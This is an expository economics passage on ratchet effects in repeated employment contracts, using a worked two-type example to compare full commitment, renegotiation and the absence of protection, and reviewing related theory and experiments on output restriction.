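# Ratchet effects in repeated contracts when past terms set workers' outside options

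## Private information, rents and what a worker can fall back on

Contract theory, the study of agreements between parties who know different things, helps explain what happens when an employer must always offer workers at least what they had last year. If the employer knew everything about its workers, it would pay each of them just enough to stay, and they would gain nothing from a guarantee of last year's terms. But workers know things about themselves that the employer doesn't, such as how tiring they find the work, so it ends up paying some of them more than they would have settled for. If those workers can then insist on being no worse off next year, they become entitled to a gain they received only because the employer lacked information.

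The principal is the party that designs and offers the contract, usually a firm. A worker's type is whatever the worker privately knows that matters for the contract, such as the cost of effort or how much more they dislike one task than another. A mechanism is the menu of contracts that the principal offers in a given period, from which each type picks. The menu is incentive compatible if each type prefers the contract meant for it. Reservation utility is what a worker gets by refusing the new offer, and it may differ by type. An information rent is what a worker gets above the original outside option because their type is private.

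Restricting the firm to a menu with one contract per type doesn't limit what it can achieve, even though real firms run interviews, trial periods and bonus schemes. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, give the standard proof of this result, known as the revelation principle. However elaborate the scheme, each type ends up with some output and some pay, and the firm could have offered those results as a menu. No type would want to swap, because it could already have had the other type's result under the elaborate scheme by behaving like that type.

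### A firm that cannot see its workers' costs

The running example is a special case of the two-type model in Laffont and Martimort's textbook. A worker produces q units at a cost of either 1 or 2 per unit, each with probability 1/2. Only the worker knows which, but the firm knows the odds. The firm earns sq − q²/2 minus pay, where s is the strength of demand, so each further unit is worth less than the one before. The firm makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and a worker who refuses gets 0. A court can enforce both the output and the pay.

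If the firm can see costs, it expands each worker's output until the last unit is worth what it costs to make, which means s − q = 1 for the low-cost worker and s − q = 2 for the high-cost worker. The efficient outputs are therefore s − 1 and s − 2, and the firm pays each worker only their cost. At s = 5, the low-cost worker makes 4 units and is paid 4, the high-cost worker makes 3 units and is paid 6, and expected profit is 6.25.

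If the employer cannot observe workers' costs but still offers the same two contracts, a low-cost worker gets 4 − 4 = 0 from the contract meant for them and 6 − 3 = 3 from the other one. All workers therefore choose to produce 3 units for 6, and profit drops to 4.5.

To do better, the firm has to respect what each type could get by posing as the other. Write q₁ and q₂ for the outputs of the workers with unit costs 1 and 2, and u₁ and u₂ for what they have left after subtracting their costs from their pay. The constraints are:

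- u₁ ≥ u₂ + q₂. A low-cost worker who takes the high-cost contract gets what the high-cost worker gets, plus a saving of 1 on every unit.
- u₂ ≥ u₁ − q₁. A high-cost worker who takes the low-cost contract loses 1 on every unit compared with the low-cost worker.
- u₁ ≥ 0 and u₂ ≥ 0, or the worker walks away.

Adding the first two constraints gives q₁ ≥ q₂, so under any incentive-compatible menu the high-cost worker produces no more than the low-cost one. A quick way to find the rents is to guess which constraints bind and check the others afterwards. The firm has no reason to overpay, so it sets u₂ = 0 and then u₁ = q₂, which makes the low-cost worker's rent equal to the high-cost worker's output.

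Expected profit is then

½(sq₁ − q₁²/2 − q₁) + ½(sq₂ − q₂²/2 − 2q₂) − ½q₂,

where the last term is the expected rent. The low-cost worker's output appears only in the first bracket, so the firm leaves it at the efficient s − 1. The high-cost worker's output appears twice, once as a source of profit and once as a source of rent. Setting the marginal gain equal to the marginal rent gives s − q₂ − 2 = 1, so q₂ = s − 3 instead of the efficient s − 2. The constraint left out of the calculation holds comfortably: a high-cost worker who took the low-cost contract would end up at −2.

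At s = 5, the menu is 4 units for a pay of 6, or 2 units for a pay of 4. The low-cost worker gets a rent of 2 and the high-cost worker gets none. The firm makes 6 on the low-cost worker and 4 on the high-cost worker, an expected profit of 5.

| Menu at s = 5 | Low-cost worker | High-cost worker | Low-cost worker's rent | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm sees costs | 4 units for 4 | 3 units for 6 | 0 | 6.25 |
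| Same menu, costs hidden | takes 3 units for 6 | 3 units for 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Efficient outputs, rent paid | 4 units for 7 | 3 units for 6 | 3 | 4.75 |
| One-period optimum | 4 units for 6 | 2 units for 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Low-cost workers only | 4 units for 4 | no contract | 0 | 4 |

To reduce the low-cost worker's rent, the firm cuts the output of the high-cost worker, who gets no rent. The low-cost worker could take the high-cost worker's contract instead, and that contract is less tempting when it calls for less output. Cutting the high-cost worker's output from 3 units to 2 loses 0.5 of profit on that worker and saves 1 of rent on the low-cost worker. The two types are equally likely, so the cut raises expected profit. Cutting from 2 to 1 would lose 1.5 to save 1, so the firm stops at 2. As Laffont and Martimort explain, some cut always raises profit, because output near the efficient level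 adds almost nothing to profit before rent, while each unit here adds 1 to the low-cost worker's rent. Equivalently, the firm treats each unit of the high-cost worker's output as if it cost 3, with 2 for effort and 1 for the rent it adds.

This is wasteful, in that the firm and the workers together gain 6 on average when 6.25 was available. That doesn't mean that anyone could do better, because a regulator who knew no more than the firm would face the same constraints and could only change the balance between waste and rent.

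In this solution the rent is s − 3, so it rises and falls one for one with demand. At s = 3 or below it disappears, because the firm stops hiring high-cost workers. The pattern also holds with many types. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) restates the general result that the firm sets output below the efficient level for every type except the most efficient.

### The same contract every year

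Suppose the firm hires the same worker for many years, and neither the worker's cost nor demand changes. Suppose also that the firm has full commitment, the power to fix all future terms at the start and never revise them. After the first year the firm knows the worker's type, since the two types picked different contracts, so one might expect it to exploit that information.

The firm does best by ignoring what it has learned. In a two-year contract, a low-cost worker who poses as high-cost has to do so in both years and saves 1 on every unit, so the rent over the two years is the high-cost worker's first-year output plus the second-year output. Expected profit is therefore the sum of two yearly expressions, each identical to the one above, and the same outputs maximise both. At s = 5 the firm offers 4 units for 6 or 2 units for 4 in both years, makes an expected profit of 5 a year, and leaves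 the low-cost worker a rent of 2 a year. Discounting the second year doesn't change these offers, because it scales that year's profit and rent equally.

*Regulation and Information in a Continuing Relationship* (Baron and Besanko, 1984) is the early analysis of long relationships under full commitment. Its principal is a regulator, and the private information is a firm's cost. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (Devanur, Peres and Sivan, 2014) generalises one consequence, that a principal without commitment can never do better than one with it. It argues that a long scheme that beat the repeated one-period optimum would imply a one-period scheme that beat the one-period optimum. In the running example, if some ten-year scheme earned more than 50, the firm could offer each type's average yearly output and pay under that scheme as a one-year menu. Neither type would want to swap,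 since neither wanted the other's ten-year path. The firm would earn at least as much from steady output as from output that varies, because each further unit is worth less than the last. The one-year menu would therefore earn more than 5, which no one-year menu can do.

That makes 5 a year a ceiling for every version of the example in which demand stays at 5 and types stay fixed. If demand varies in a way the firm can write into the contract, the firm can still treat each year separately, using s − 1 and s − 3 with that year's s. Rents then shrink in years of low demand. If each worker's cost is instead drawn afresh every year, repeating the one-year contract is no longer optimal. Laffont and Martimort show that a worker who signs before learning next year's cost knows no more about it than the firm does, so the firm can recover the expected future rent through lower pay now and ask for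 the efficient outputs from the second year on.

Full commitment is a strong assumption. At the start of the second year the firm knows that a particular worker is high-cost, but it still asks for 2 units when 3 would create an extra 0.5 to share. Both sides would accept a change. Replacing a contract in force with another that both sides accept is called renegotiation. If workers expect it, the firm has to leave a larger rent to learn their costs in the first year. A low-cost worker who foresees that high-cost workers will make 3 units in the second year can get 2 + 3 = 5 over two years by posing as one of them, so the rent rises from 4 to 5. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation*, a study of how regulators control firms over time, describes the problem under absolute commitment as "essentially static" and rejects the assumption of absolute commitment on empirical grounds. The repeated contract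 is therefore best read as a benchmark that shows what the firm would choose if nobody could reopen the contract.

### Where the fallback comes from

So far a worker who says no gets 0. That number can come from at least three places, and they behave differently over time.

The simplest fallback is unemployment. If being out of work is worth 1 to both types, the firm adds 1 to the pay in both contracts, asks for the same outputs, and earns 4 instead of 5. The low-cost worker still gets 2 more than the outside option. At s = 5, once unemployment is worth more than 2, the firm does better by hiring only low-cost workers. But the firm's offers this year don't affect what unemployment will be worth next year.

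A rival's offer can be worth different amounts to different types. Suppose another firm advertises 4 units of work for a pay of 7. A low-cost worker would gain 3 from this offer, while a high-cost worker would lose 1 and so still falls back on unemployment. The first firm now faces reservation utilities of 3 and 0, and it would lose every low-cost worker if it kept the menu that was optimal before. In this case, what workers can fall back on depends on the rival's contract design but not on the first firm's.

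The third source is the worker's own past terms. A collective agreement might guarantee that nobody loses from a reorganisation, or a worker might have the right to demand the old assignment. The worker's reservation utility is then what the previous period's mechanism gave them, and the firm must offer at least that much. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2025) has a model in which each period's mechanism sets the next period's floor. In the running example, the one-period optimum at s = 5 leaves a floor of 2 for the low-cost worker and 0 for the high-cost worker. A rival's offer can also create floors that differ by type, but here they result from the firm's own choice of mechanism.

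### Two ratchets

In the better-known ratchet, the one on targets, workers hide their ability because revealing it leads to harder terms later. Laffont and Tirole (1988) modeled this formally in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, with a principal who cannot commit. The running example at s = 5 shows the effect if the firm rewrites everything after the first year and workers have only unemployment to fall back on. A low-cost worker who picks 4 units for 6 earns a rent of 2 but reveals the low cost, so the next year the firm offers 4 units for 4 and the rent is gone. Picking 2 units for 4 would also be worth 2 in the first year, and a firm convinced that the worker was high-cost would then offer 3 units for 6, worth another 3. The worker therefore earns 5 over the two years by holding back, compared with 2 by working hard in the first.

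The ratchet on rents works in the opposite direction. Rents rise with demand but don't fall with it, because a rent once granted becomes the worker's floor. Suppose demand is 5 in the first year and 4 in the second. A firm free to follow demand would cut the low-cost worker's rent from 2 to 1, but a worker with a floor of 2 can refuse. If demand then rises to 6, the one-period optimum carries a rent of 3, which becomes the new floor if the firm grants it. In this case the worker has little to fear from a good year, but the firm has a reason to hold back. A myopic principal, one that ignores the effect of today's mechanism on tomorrow's floor, grants the 3 anyway. A forward-looking principal considers that effect and may prefer to hire less in the good year so that it owes less in the bad one.

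## When nothing protects past terms

Soviet factory managers had nothing like a floor. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* (Bhaskar 2014) recounts, from Joseph Berliner's 1957 work on Soviet industry, that a factory which met or exceeded its target got a higher one in later years, so its manager had less reason to raise output. Piece-rate workers have long had the same worry. Laffont and Tirole mention garment workers at Levi's who hid finished stock to avoid looking too productive.

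Economists first modeled the ratchet on targets with a planner who follows a fixed rule. They later modeled it with a principal who infers from past output what each worker can do and then offers whatever terms suit the principal best.

### A fixed rule for raising targets

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, took the planner's rule as given and worked out how it affects performance. In a simple version, a worker earns a bonus of b for every unit above a target and loses b for every unit below it. The target then moves by a share λ of the difference:

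next year's target = this year's target + λ × (output − this year's target).

Suppose the worker makes one extra unit this year and leaves output in every later year unchanged. The worker gains b now. Next year's target is higher by λ, which costs the worker λb. But the higher target also means that next year's output beats it by less, so the following year's target is higher by only λ(1 − λ), the one after that by λ(1 − λ)², and so on. At an interest rate of r, the present value of these losses is

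b[λ/(1 + r) + λ(1 − λ)/(1 + r)² + …] = bλ/(r + λ).

Subtracting this from b leaves br/(r + λ), or b/(1 + λ/r), which is the bonus rate the worker responds to. With r = 0.1 and λ = 0.3, it is a quarter of b. A worker whose effort costs 1 per unit would need a bonus of at least 4 per unit for an extra unit to be worth making.

The increases in the target (0.3, 0.21, 0.147 and so on) add up to one unit, so the worker eventually gives back the whole bonus and gains only from having had the money early. The incentive therefore depends heavily on the interest rate, and frequent reviews weaken it more. If the firm revises the target every month with the same λ, the monthly interest rate is about 0.8% and the worker responds as if the bonus were less than 3% of its actual size.

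But a firm that sticks to a known rule can correct for this by multiplying the bonus by 1 + λ/r, here by four, and adjusting basic pay to compensate. Revising targets may even be worthwhile, since past output helps show what a reasonable target would be. In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) report that Bengt Holmström showed that a planner who commits to a revision rule generally does better than one who fixes the target for good. They object to this line of work because planners rarely commit to any rule at all.

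### A planner that draws its own conclusions

In the model of Freixas and colleagues, a planner deals with one firm over two periods. The firm knows whether its productivity is high or low. The planner pays it a lump sum plus a bonus per unit of output, and each period sets a new payment scheme that is best given what the planner has learned.

A low-productivity firm gets no rent in the second period, whatever the planner believes, so in the first it produces the output that is most profitable at the time. A high-productivity firm can do the same, or it can copy the low-productivity firm's output. Copying reduces its profit now but gets it easier terms later. If the loss is larger than anything the firm could gain later, it produces its own most profitable output and the planner learns its type (separation). If the loss is small enough, both types produce the same amount and the planner learns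 nothing (pooling). In between, the high-productivity firm copies with the probability that makes it indifferent between copying and not copying. The less often it copies, the more confident the planner is that a firm with low output is unproductive, and the better the terms a copier gets.

The planner can influence this choice through the first-period bonus. In the case that the paper treats as well-behaved, a larger bonus means a firm loses more by holding back, so the best first-period bonus is at least as large as the one-period optimum. Getting the more productive firm to reveal itself for certain may take a very large bonus. In the paper's worked example, costs rise with the square of output. If the two periods are equally important, a firm that is twice as productive as the other type reveals itself for certain only if the bonus is about 1.4 times what a unit is worth to the planner.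 If the firm is only 10% more productive, the bonus must be 3.3 times that value. Telling such similar firms apart is not worth the cost, and the planner does better to let them pool.

The planner can also set first-period terms so harsh that a low-productivity firm doesn't operate. Freixas and colleagues show that this can be the best policy even when the planner would want both types to operate if there were only one period, because a productive firm must then give up a whole period's output to pass as a less productive one.

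### Taking the money and quitting

In the running example, the firm can offer any menu of outputs and payments, which makes it easier to reward workers for revealing a low cost but also creates a new problem. Here s = 5, there are two years with no discounting, and workers' types don't change. The firm can commit only to this year's contracts, and a worker who refuses next year's offer gets 0.

As before, a low-cost worker who poses as high-cost earns a rent of 2 in the first year and 3 in the second, while one who reveals a low cost earns no rent in the second year. The firm therefore has to offer low-cost workers a rent of 5 in the first year to get them to reveal their costs, for example by paying 9 for 4 units.

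But a high-cost worker can take that contract too. Making 4 units costs them 8, so they gain 1. The firm now believes they are low-cost and offers them 4 to make 4 units in the second year, so they quit. They are still better off by 1, because the contract meant for them would have given them a gain of 0 in both years. Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei (2025), in *Turning the Ratchet*, call this the "take-the-money-and-run" strategy. It doesn't work in the one-year problem, where a high-cost worker who took the low-cost contract lost 2.

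With q₁ and q₂ as the first-year outputs of low-cost and high-cost workers, and u₁ and u₂ as their first-year gains, the constraints are now:

- u₁ ≥ u₂ + q₂ + 3. A low-cost worker who poses as high-cost also gains 3 in the second year.
- u₂ ≥ u₁ − q₁. A high-cost worker who poses as low-cost loses 1 per unit relative to the low-cost worker, then quits.

Adding them gives q₁ ≥ q₂ + 3, so the gap between the two outputs must be at least 3 units, compared with 1 at the efficient outputs and 2 at the one-year optimum. The firm can create this gap by asking more of low-cost workers, less of high-cost workers, or both. With the gap held at 3, expected profit is highest when q₁ + q₂ = 6, so the best separating menu offers 4.5 units for 9 or 1.5 units for 3. High-cost workers gain nothing by taking the larger contract, since 4.5 units cost them exactly 9.

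The firm can instead offer everyone 3 units for 6 in the first year. It makes 4.5, learns nothing, and uses the ordinary one-year menu in the second year.

| Two-year plan at s = 5 | First-year menu | Second-year menu | Low-cost worker's total rent | Total expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | 4 for 6, or 2 for 4 | 4 for 6, or 2 for 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Separation in year one | 4.5 for 9, or 1.5 for 3 | 4 for 4, or 3 for 6 | 4.5 | 9.625 |
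| Pooling in year one | 3 for 6 | 4 for 6, or 2 for 4 | 5 | 9.5 |

Separation is slightly better for the firm here. It also distorts the low-cost worker's output, which the one-period solution never does. The worker makes 4.5 units, although the last half-unit costs more to produce than it is worth. Even though nothing protects their terms, low-cost workers do better under either plan than they would if the firm could commit, because they can hide that their costs are low. The firm earns less than it would if it could commit not to rewrite the contract.

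Adding a third year makes it more profitable to pool workers in the first year than to separate them. To separate them at the start, the firm must compensate a low-cost worker for giving up two later years of easy terms, worth 6, so first-year outputs must be 6 units apart. The best such menu lets workers choose between producing 6 units for 12 and not working. It earns nothing in the first year and 12.5 over three years. Pooling everyone in the first year and then following the separating plan above earns 4.5 + 9.625 = 14.125.

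### Why close types pool

The 3-unit gap stays the same even when the workers' costs are close. If the unit costs were 1.9 and 2, a low-cost worker would save only 0.1 on each unit, both now and later. The rent the firm has to offer would be much smaller, but so would a high-cost worker's loss from taking the larger contract. These effects cancel, so the outputs would still have to be 3 units apart, although the efficient outputs would differ by only 0.1. With ten types whose unit costs are spread between 1 and 2, each neighboring pair would need a gap of at least 3, so the most productive worker would have to make at least 27 units more than the least productive.

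Laffont and Tirole prove the general version in a model where a regulator pays for a project in each of two periods and sees what it cost, but doesn't know how efficient the manager is. Efficiency can take any value in a range. They show that no first-period scheme, however generous, can get every type of manager to reveal their efficiency. A manager who imitates someone very slightly less efficient loses almost nothing in the first period, because they move only a tiny distance from their best point on the scheme. The second-period gain is also small, but it is proportional to the difference in efficiency, so it exceeds the loss when the two types are close enough. A first-period scheme that rewarded looking efficient could offset this gain, but then each manager would want to imitate someone slightly *more* efficient, because they could leave rather than accept the harsh terms that follow.

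That exit option distinguishes this model from standard signaling models, such as those in which students acquire education to impress employers. In those models, a person loses about as much from looking slightly worse as they gain from looking slightly better, and the two can balance. Here, a manager whom the regulator overrates can exit, and so loses nothing in the second period.

Laffont and Tirole also show that when the range of possible efficiencies is narrow, the regulator can't beat a single cost target for everyone unless almost all types choose the same cost, or the types switch back and forth between costs in an extremely complicated pattern. In a single period, by contrast, the regulator would separate all the types even over a narrow range. They couldn't prove that the single target is always optimal, but their result is enough to explain why repeated relationships without commitment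 would have weak incentives.

Weak incentives don't necessarily lower average effort. When the cost of effort is quadratic and types are evenly spread, Laffont and Tirole find that average first-period effort under the best single target is the same as under full commitment. Efficient managers can meet the target with little effort, while inefficient ones must work hard, and some inefficient managers work harder than they would if the regulator had full information. Similarly, the pooled contract in the running example requires 3 units from everyone instead of 4 from some and 2 from others.

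Bhaskar shows that a worker's freedom to quit can keep a firm from getting the effort it wants, even if the worker has no private information at the start. In his model, a firm has installed new machinery and neither side knows how hard the job is. The firm sees output but not effort. A worker who slacks a little leads the firm to think that the job is harder than it is, and gets easier terms the next year. The firm can deter this by making pay rise more steeply with output, but then the worker wants to work harder than the firm intends, collect the high pay, and quit if the firm concludes that the job is easy. If the worker can vary effort continuously, no first-year contract can make the worker choose any particular level between the minimum and the maximum. A long-term contract solves this problem if both sides can commit to it.

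### What lets the firm learn

A longer relationship gives the firm more time to use what it learns, but it also gives the worker more to lose. *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect* (Gerardi and Maestri, 2020) extends the problem to an infinite horizon. According to Ekmekci and colleagues' summary, pooling is the only equilibrium outcome when both sides are very patient and inefficient workers are not too rare. In the running example, permanent pooling would mean 3 units for a payment of 6 every year. The firm would make 4.5 a year instead of the 5 it could earn with commitment, and low-cost workers would keep a rent of 3 a year.

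Changes in business conditions help more, as does competition between employers for workers who have proved themselves. In the running example, a low-cost worker gains from hiding only because the firm will want 3 units from high-cost workers next year. If demand next year will be 3 instead of 5, the firm will want only 1 unit from them, and hiding brings only 1. The firm can then keep this year's outputs at 4 and 2 and pay a low-cost worker 7, for a rent of 3. A high-cost worker would lose 1 by taking that contract, so none would take it and then quit.

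Acharya and Ortner (2017), in *Progressive Learning*, build a theory on this. Their worker either works or doesn't in each period and has a low or high cost. The work is worth more to the firm in good periods than in bad ones, and in a bad period it is worth less than the high cost. In a good period, the firm pays enough to attract everyone and learns nothing. In a bad period, it wants only low-cost workers. To attract them it must pay their cost plus the rent they expect to lose later by revealing it, but the pay can't exceed the high cost or everyone will accept. Let δ be the weight on the second of two periods and 1 − δ the weight on the first. Both requirements can hold only if

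δ/(1 − δ) × (probability that the second period is good) ≤ 1.

If the second period matters twice as much as the first, the chance of a good second period can be at most one half. The firm therefore learns in bad times, when the future looks poor too.

Two identical firms can therefore end up in different positions because one had an early slump. Acharya and Ortner show that over many periods the firm may learn workers' costs gradually, and under some conditions learns them completely and captures all the gains from then on. If conditions never change and the future matters more than the present, it learns nothing. Acharya and Ortner point to earlier findings that productivity rises after recessions and that recessions depress workers' pay for a long time. Both findings fit the model, but neither is strong evidence for it, since recessions affect productivity and pay in many other ways.

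A firm with many workers may also be able to make its promises believable. In the two-year example with demand at 5 throughout, suppose workers trusted the firm to pay part of the rent late. It could offer low-cost workers 8 for 4 units in the first year and 5 for 4 units in the second. They would earn 4 + 1 = 5, as much as by hiding. High-cost workers would gain nothing from the first-year contract and would refuse the second. If the firm offered high-cost workers 4 for 2 units and then 6 for 3 units, it would make 9.75 over the two years, more than under either plan without trust. But by the second year it would know which workers are low-cost and would rather pay them 4 than 5.

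Ekmekci and colleagues ask when a firm would pay what it promised. In their model, the firm employs a large population of workers indefinitely and can commit for only one period at a time, but all the workers see whether it keeps its word. If it exploits one worker who has revealed a low cost, the others stop revealing theirs. The firm therefore does best to learn slowly, with a new group of low-cost workers revealing their costs each period, so that exploiting anyone would always stop it from learning more.

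For the first several periods after a worker comes forward, the firm asks for more than the efficient output and pays what that output would cost a high-cost worker. This gives a low-cost worker a rent and a high-cost worker none. After that, the firm asks for the efficient output and pays only the worker's true cost. The firm would like to pay the whole rent immediately, because it will be tempted to keep any money it owes later. But a payment that large in one period would attract high-cost workers who plan to leave, so the firm has to spread the rent out.

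This works if the information the firm has yet to learn is worth more to it than the cost of keeping its promises, including the rents it still owes and the waste from overwork. Ekmekci and colleagues find that when the parties are patient enough, either all the low-cost workers eventually reveal themselves or none do. The threat is effective only if workers hear about each other's treatment and the firm still has a lot to learn. It would have no effect in the final year of the running example.

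### Do workers hold back?

Accounts of workers who deliberately limit output go back at least to Stanley Mathewson's 1931 study of American workplaces. Bhaskar notes that in several such studies, workers as a group enforced a norm of low output and punished those who broke it. How much workers hold back is hard to measure because an outsider doesn't know what they could have produced.

Cardella and Depew got around this with an experiment, reported in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (2016) and later published as *Output restriction and the ratchet effect* (2018). Participants at Texas Tech University stuffed donation requests into envelopes for two ten-minute periods, starting at 20 cents per envelope. In a control group of 42 people, the rate stayed at 20 cents however many they finished, so they had no reason to hold back. Another 45 people knew that if they finished more than 29 envelopes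 in the first period, their rate would drop to 10 cents in the second. For someone with the control group's average speed, stopping at 29 was worth about $3.30 over the session.

In the first period, the control group averaged 34.6 envelopes and the group facing a possible cut averaged 29.4. Only 24% of the control group finished 29 or fewer, compared with 71% of the group facing a possible cut. More than a third of that second group stopped at exactly 28 or 29, as did one person in the control group. This difference is hard to explain except as deliberate restraint.

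Cardella and Depew then made the cut depend on the group. Seven people worked separately, and all lost half their rate if four or more exceeded 29. Average output was 33.5, not significantly different from the control group, apparently because each person hoped the others would hold back. When the seven could talk for three minutes beforehand, 53% finished 29 or fewer and the average dropped to 31.7. In *Turning the Ratchet*, communication between workers helps the firm by making its promises credible. This experiment involved no promises, and talking helped workers restrict output together.

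Holding back also reduced later output. In the second period, people who had faced an individual cut averaged 39.8 envelopes, compared with 44.6 in the control group. A lower rate explains little of this difference, because another group whose rate always dropped to 10 cents still averaged 43.6. Cardella and Depew attribute most of the difference to lost practice, which they estimate reduced output by at least 9%.

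The experiment shows that people respond to a ratchet when they know exactly how it works. But the experimenters announced the threshold and the penalty in advance, so their rule is closer to Weitzman's fixed rule than to a principal who draws their own conclusions. In a real job, workers have to figure out for themselves that working fast today will hurt them later.

*Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2023) reports experiments that suggest many workers don't slow down to avoid harder targets. A warehouse company paid bonuses for speed relative to a target, and randomly assigned some of its 1,294 new hires to a scheme in which working fast would lead to harder targets. A model of fully rational workers predicted that output would drop by at least 5.5%. It dropped by 0.1%, which is indistinguishable from zero. A second experiment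 with 1,447 workers lasted ten months, to give them more time to learn, and found a drop of 1.0%. These workers did care about money, since their effort had risen by 12.5% when the company first added bonuses with fixed targets to hourly pay.

Abeler and colleagues then gave warehouse workers an online task with either the company's scheme or a simpler version of the same incentive. When asked for the best strategy, 19% of workers under the company's scheme mentioned the effect on later pay, compared with 44% under the simpler one. Workers also held back more under the simpler scheme. Those who spotted the incentive online had also responded more to it in the warehouse. So the ratchet on targets seems real but easy to miss, and a firm may escape much of the damage because its pay scheme is confusing.

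Senior managers presumably understand their bonus schemes better, but they may also have less to fear. *The Ratchet Effect*, which uses annual surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019, confirms that targets go up after a good year. Yet managers who had done well rated their next target as easier to reach, which suggests that firms raised targets by less than they could have. The pattern was stronger where managers knew more than their superiors about future performance, and where the firm's long-term commitments were more credible.

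## When each worker may keep the old contract

An enforceable contract can give workers the protection that Soviet managers and piece-rate workers lacked. Suppose the firm signs a two-year contract with each worker, and a court enforces it unless both sides agree to replace it. The firm still learns workers' costs from the contracts they pick. But it can't use that knowledge to cut a low-cost worker's pay in the second year, because the worker can refuse the new offer and keep the terms of their own contract.

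### Two years under an enforceable contract

In the running example (s = 5, two years, no discounting and costs that don't change), both sides would agree after the first year to raise a high-cost worker's output from 2 units to 3. Because a low-cost worker could benefit from that change by posing as high-cost, the firm has to leave honest low-cost workers a total rent of 5 instead of 4. It can do this by paying 6.5 for 4 units each year, a rent of 2.5 a year.

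Without protection, the firm would have to pay the whole 5 at once, which would attract high-cost workers who take the money and quit. Because the court guarantees the second year's rent, the firm can spread the payment. A high-cost worker who accepts the contract of 4 units for 6.5 then loses 1.5 in the first year and can't recover the loss by quitting.

The firm can split the 5 unevenly between the two years. It can pay at most 8 in the first year, because at 8 high-cost workers break even by taking the money and leaving, so at least 1 of the 5 has to wait until the second year. The firm could have offered the same payments of 8 and then 5 without a court if workers had trusted it.

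| Two-year plan at s = 5 | High-cost worker's output | Low-cost worker's total rent | Total expected profit | Profit plus expected rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment | 2, then 2 | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| Contract that both sides can replace | 2, then 3 | 5 | 9.75 | 12.25 |
| Separation with no protection | 1.5, then 3 | 4.5 | 9.625 | 11.875 |

Protection makes it easier for the firm to learn workers' costs, but the firm still has to pay for the information. Low-cost workers no longer fear that the firm will use their honesty against them. They are still tempted to hide their low costs, because the firm will later ask for more output from anyone it believes to be high-cost, and a low-cost worker gains 1 on each extra unit.

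Both the firm and the low-cost workers do better than they would with no protection. Compared with full commitment, the firm loses 0.25 and workers gain 0.5 on average. The total payoff is larger because high-cost workers produce the efficient output in the second year. The firm would therefore like to rule out renegotiation, even though doing so would lower the total.

A clause forbidding changes wouldn't help the firm, because both sides could agree to remove it. *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1990) notes that courts don't usually interfere when both parties want to replace a contract. The firm might as well write the change in from the start, with 2 units for 4 and then 3 units for 6. Such a contract is renegotiation-proof, meaning no later change would benefit both sides.

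In the running example, low-cost workers gain from renegotiation at the firm's expense. Dewatripont and Maskin argue that if a contract can cover every contingency, the possibility of renegotiation can only hurt the parties, since they could have written any renegotiated outcome into the original contract. But in their main model, the parties sign before either has private information, while workers in the running example know their costs from the start.

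### Learning more slowly

The firm can also limit renegotiation by learning less in the first year. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, a firm buys insurance against low profitability from an insurer that can see how many people the firm employs but not how profitable it is. The best contract under full commitment makes the firm employ too few people in bad times, so that a profitable firm won't pretend to be struggling. But once the insurer can tell from low employment that times are bad, both sides gain by raising employment again.

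The contract can avoid this by requiring the same employment in good and bad times in the first period, so that the insurer learns nothing. It can also allow efficient employment in the second period. Or it can leave a profitable firm indifferent, so that it sometimes chooses the employment level meant for bad times. The insurer then hesitates to offer better terms to firms that look unprofitable, because it would also have to pay more to the profitable firms that chose that level.

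In the running example, suppose half the low-cost workers pick the high-cost contract in the first year, so that one in three workers on that contract is low-cost. In the second year the firm would raise high-cost output only to 2.5 units, because going further would add more in rent than it gained in profit. This makes hiding less rewarding, but the low-cost workers who hide produce too little in the first year.

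When the two periods count equally, the firm earns more by separating all the workers than by pooling any of them. Some pooling is more profitable only if the second period counts for more than 16/9 as much as the first. If the second period lasts twice as long as the first, with no further renegotiation, full separation and full pooling both earn 14.5, while the plan in which half the low-cost workers hide their low costs earns about 14.54.

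Laffont and Tirole (1990), in *Adverse selection and renegotiation in procurement*, work out the full equilibrium of a two-period model in which a buyer and a supplier can replace their long-term contract. Dewatripont and Maskin report that the buyer in this model wants some pooling in the first period when the second is long enough. In Laffont and Tirole's earlier model of short-term contracts, no first-period scheme could separate every type. An enforceable long-term contract makes separation possible, but the buyer may still choose to delay it.

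Dewatripont (1989) studies renegotiation in labor contracts where the firm knows how profitable it is and its workers don't. In this kind of model, a firm that wants to pay less in bad times has to show that times are bad by employing fewer people than would be efficient. If the parties can rule out renegotiation, they do best to repeat the one-period contract, as in the running example. If they can't, both sides want to restore employment once the firm has shown that times are bad. A firm that expects this gives up less by claiming bad times, so low employment is less convincing evidence of them.

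Hidden effort can cause similar trouble even if nobody has private information at the start. Dewatripont and Maskin give the example of a teacher who announces a test for Tuesday so that the pupils study on Monday. Once they have studied, everyone would rather cancel the test. Likewise, after a worker has made an effort but before the results are in, both sides may want to replace a risky bonus with a fixed payment. A worker who expects this has no reason to make the effort.

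One remedy is to require workers to produce the same amount in both years. In the running example, the firm then couldn't raise high-cost output in the second year, and it would earn the full 10. The requirement would be costly if demand changed. Another remedy is to keep the firm from learning what workers chose. If an outside office kept the choices secret, the firm would have to make everyone the same second-year offer. Raising high-cost output to 3 would then raise the low-cost rent from 2 to 3 and reduce that year's profit from 5 to 4.75, so the firm would leave the contracts unchanged. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that parties may choose not to set up monitoring or accounting systems for this reason.

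Renegotiation is also less of a problem if workers' costs change. Battaglini, in *Optimality and Renegotiation in Dynamic Contracting*, finds that the full-commitment contract can then survive renegotiation, even when this year's cost predicts next year's well. In the running example, suppose each worker keeps the same cost with probability 0.6 and learns the second-year cost before the firm makes its second-year offer. Under full commitment, the firm asks workers who are high-cost in both years for 2⅔ units in the second year. Asking for 3 would be more efficient, but 40% of the workers who were high-cost in the first year are now low-cost, and each extra unit would raise their rent by 1, so the firm has no reason to renegotiate. The same holds for any probability between one half and two-thirds.

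### Long leases and falling prices

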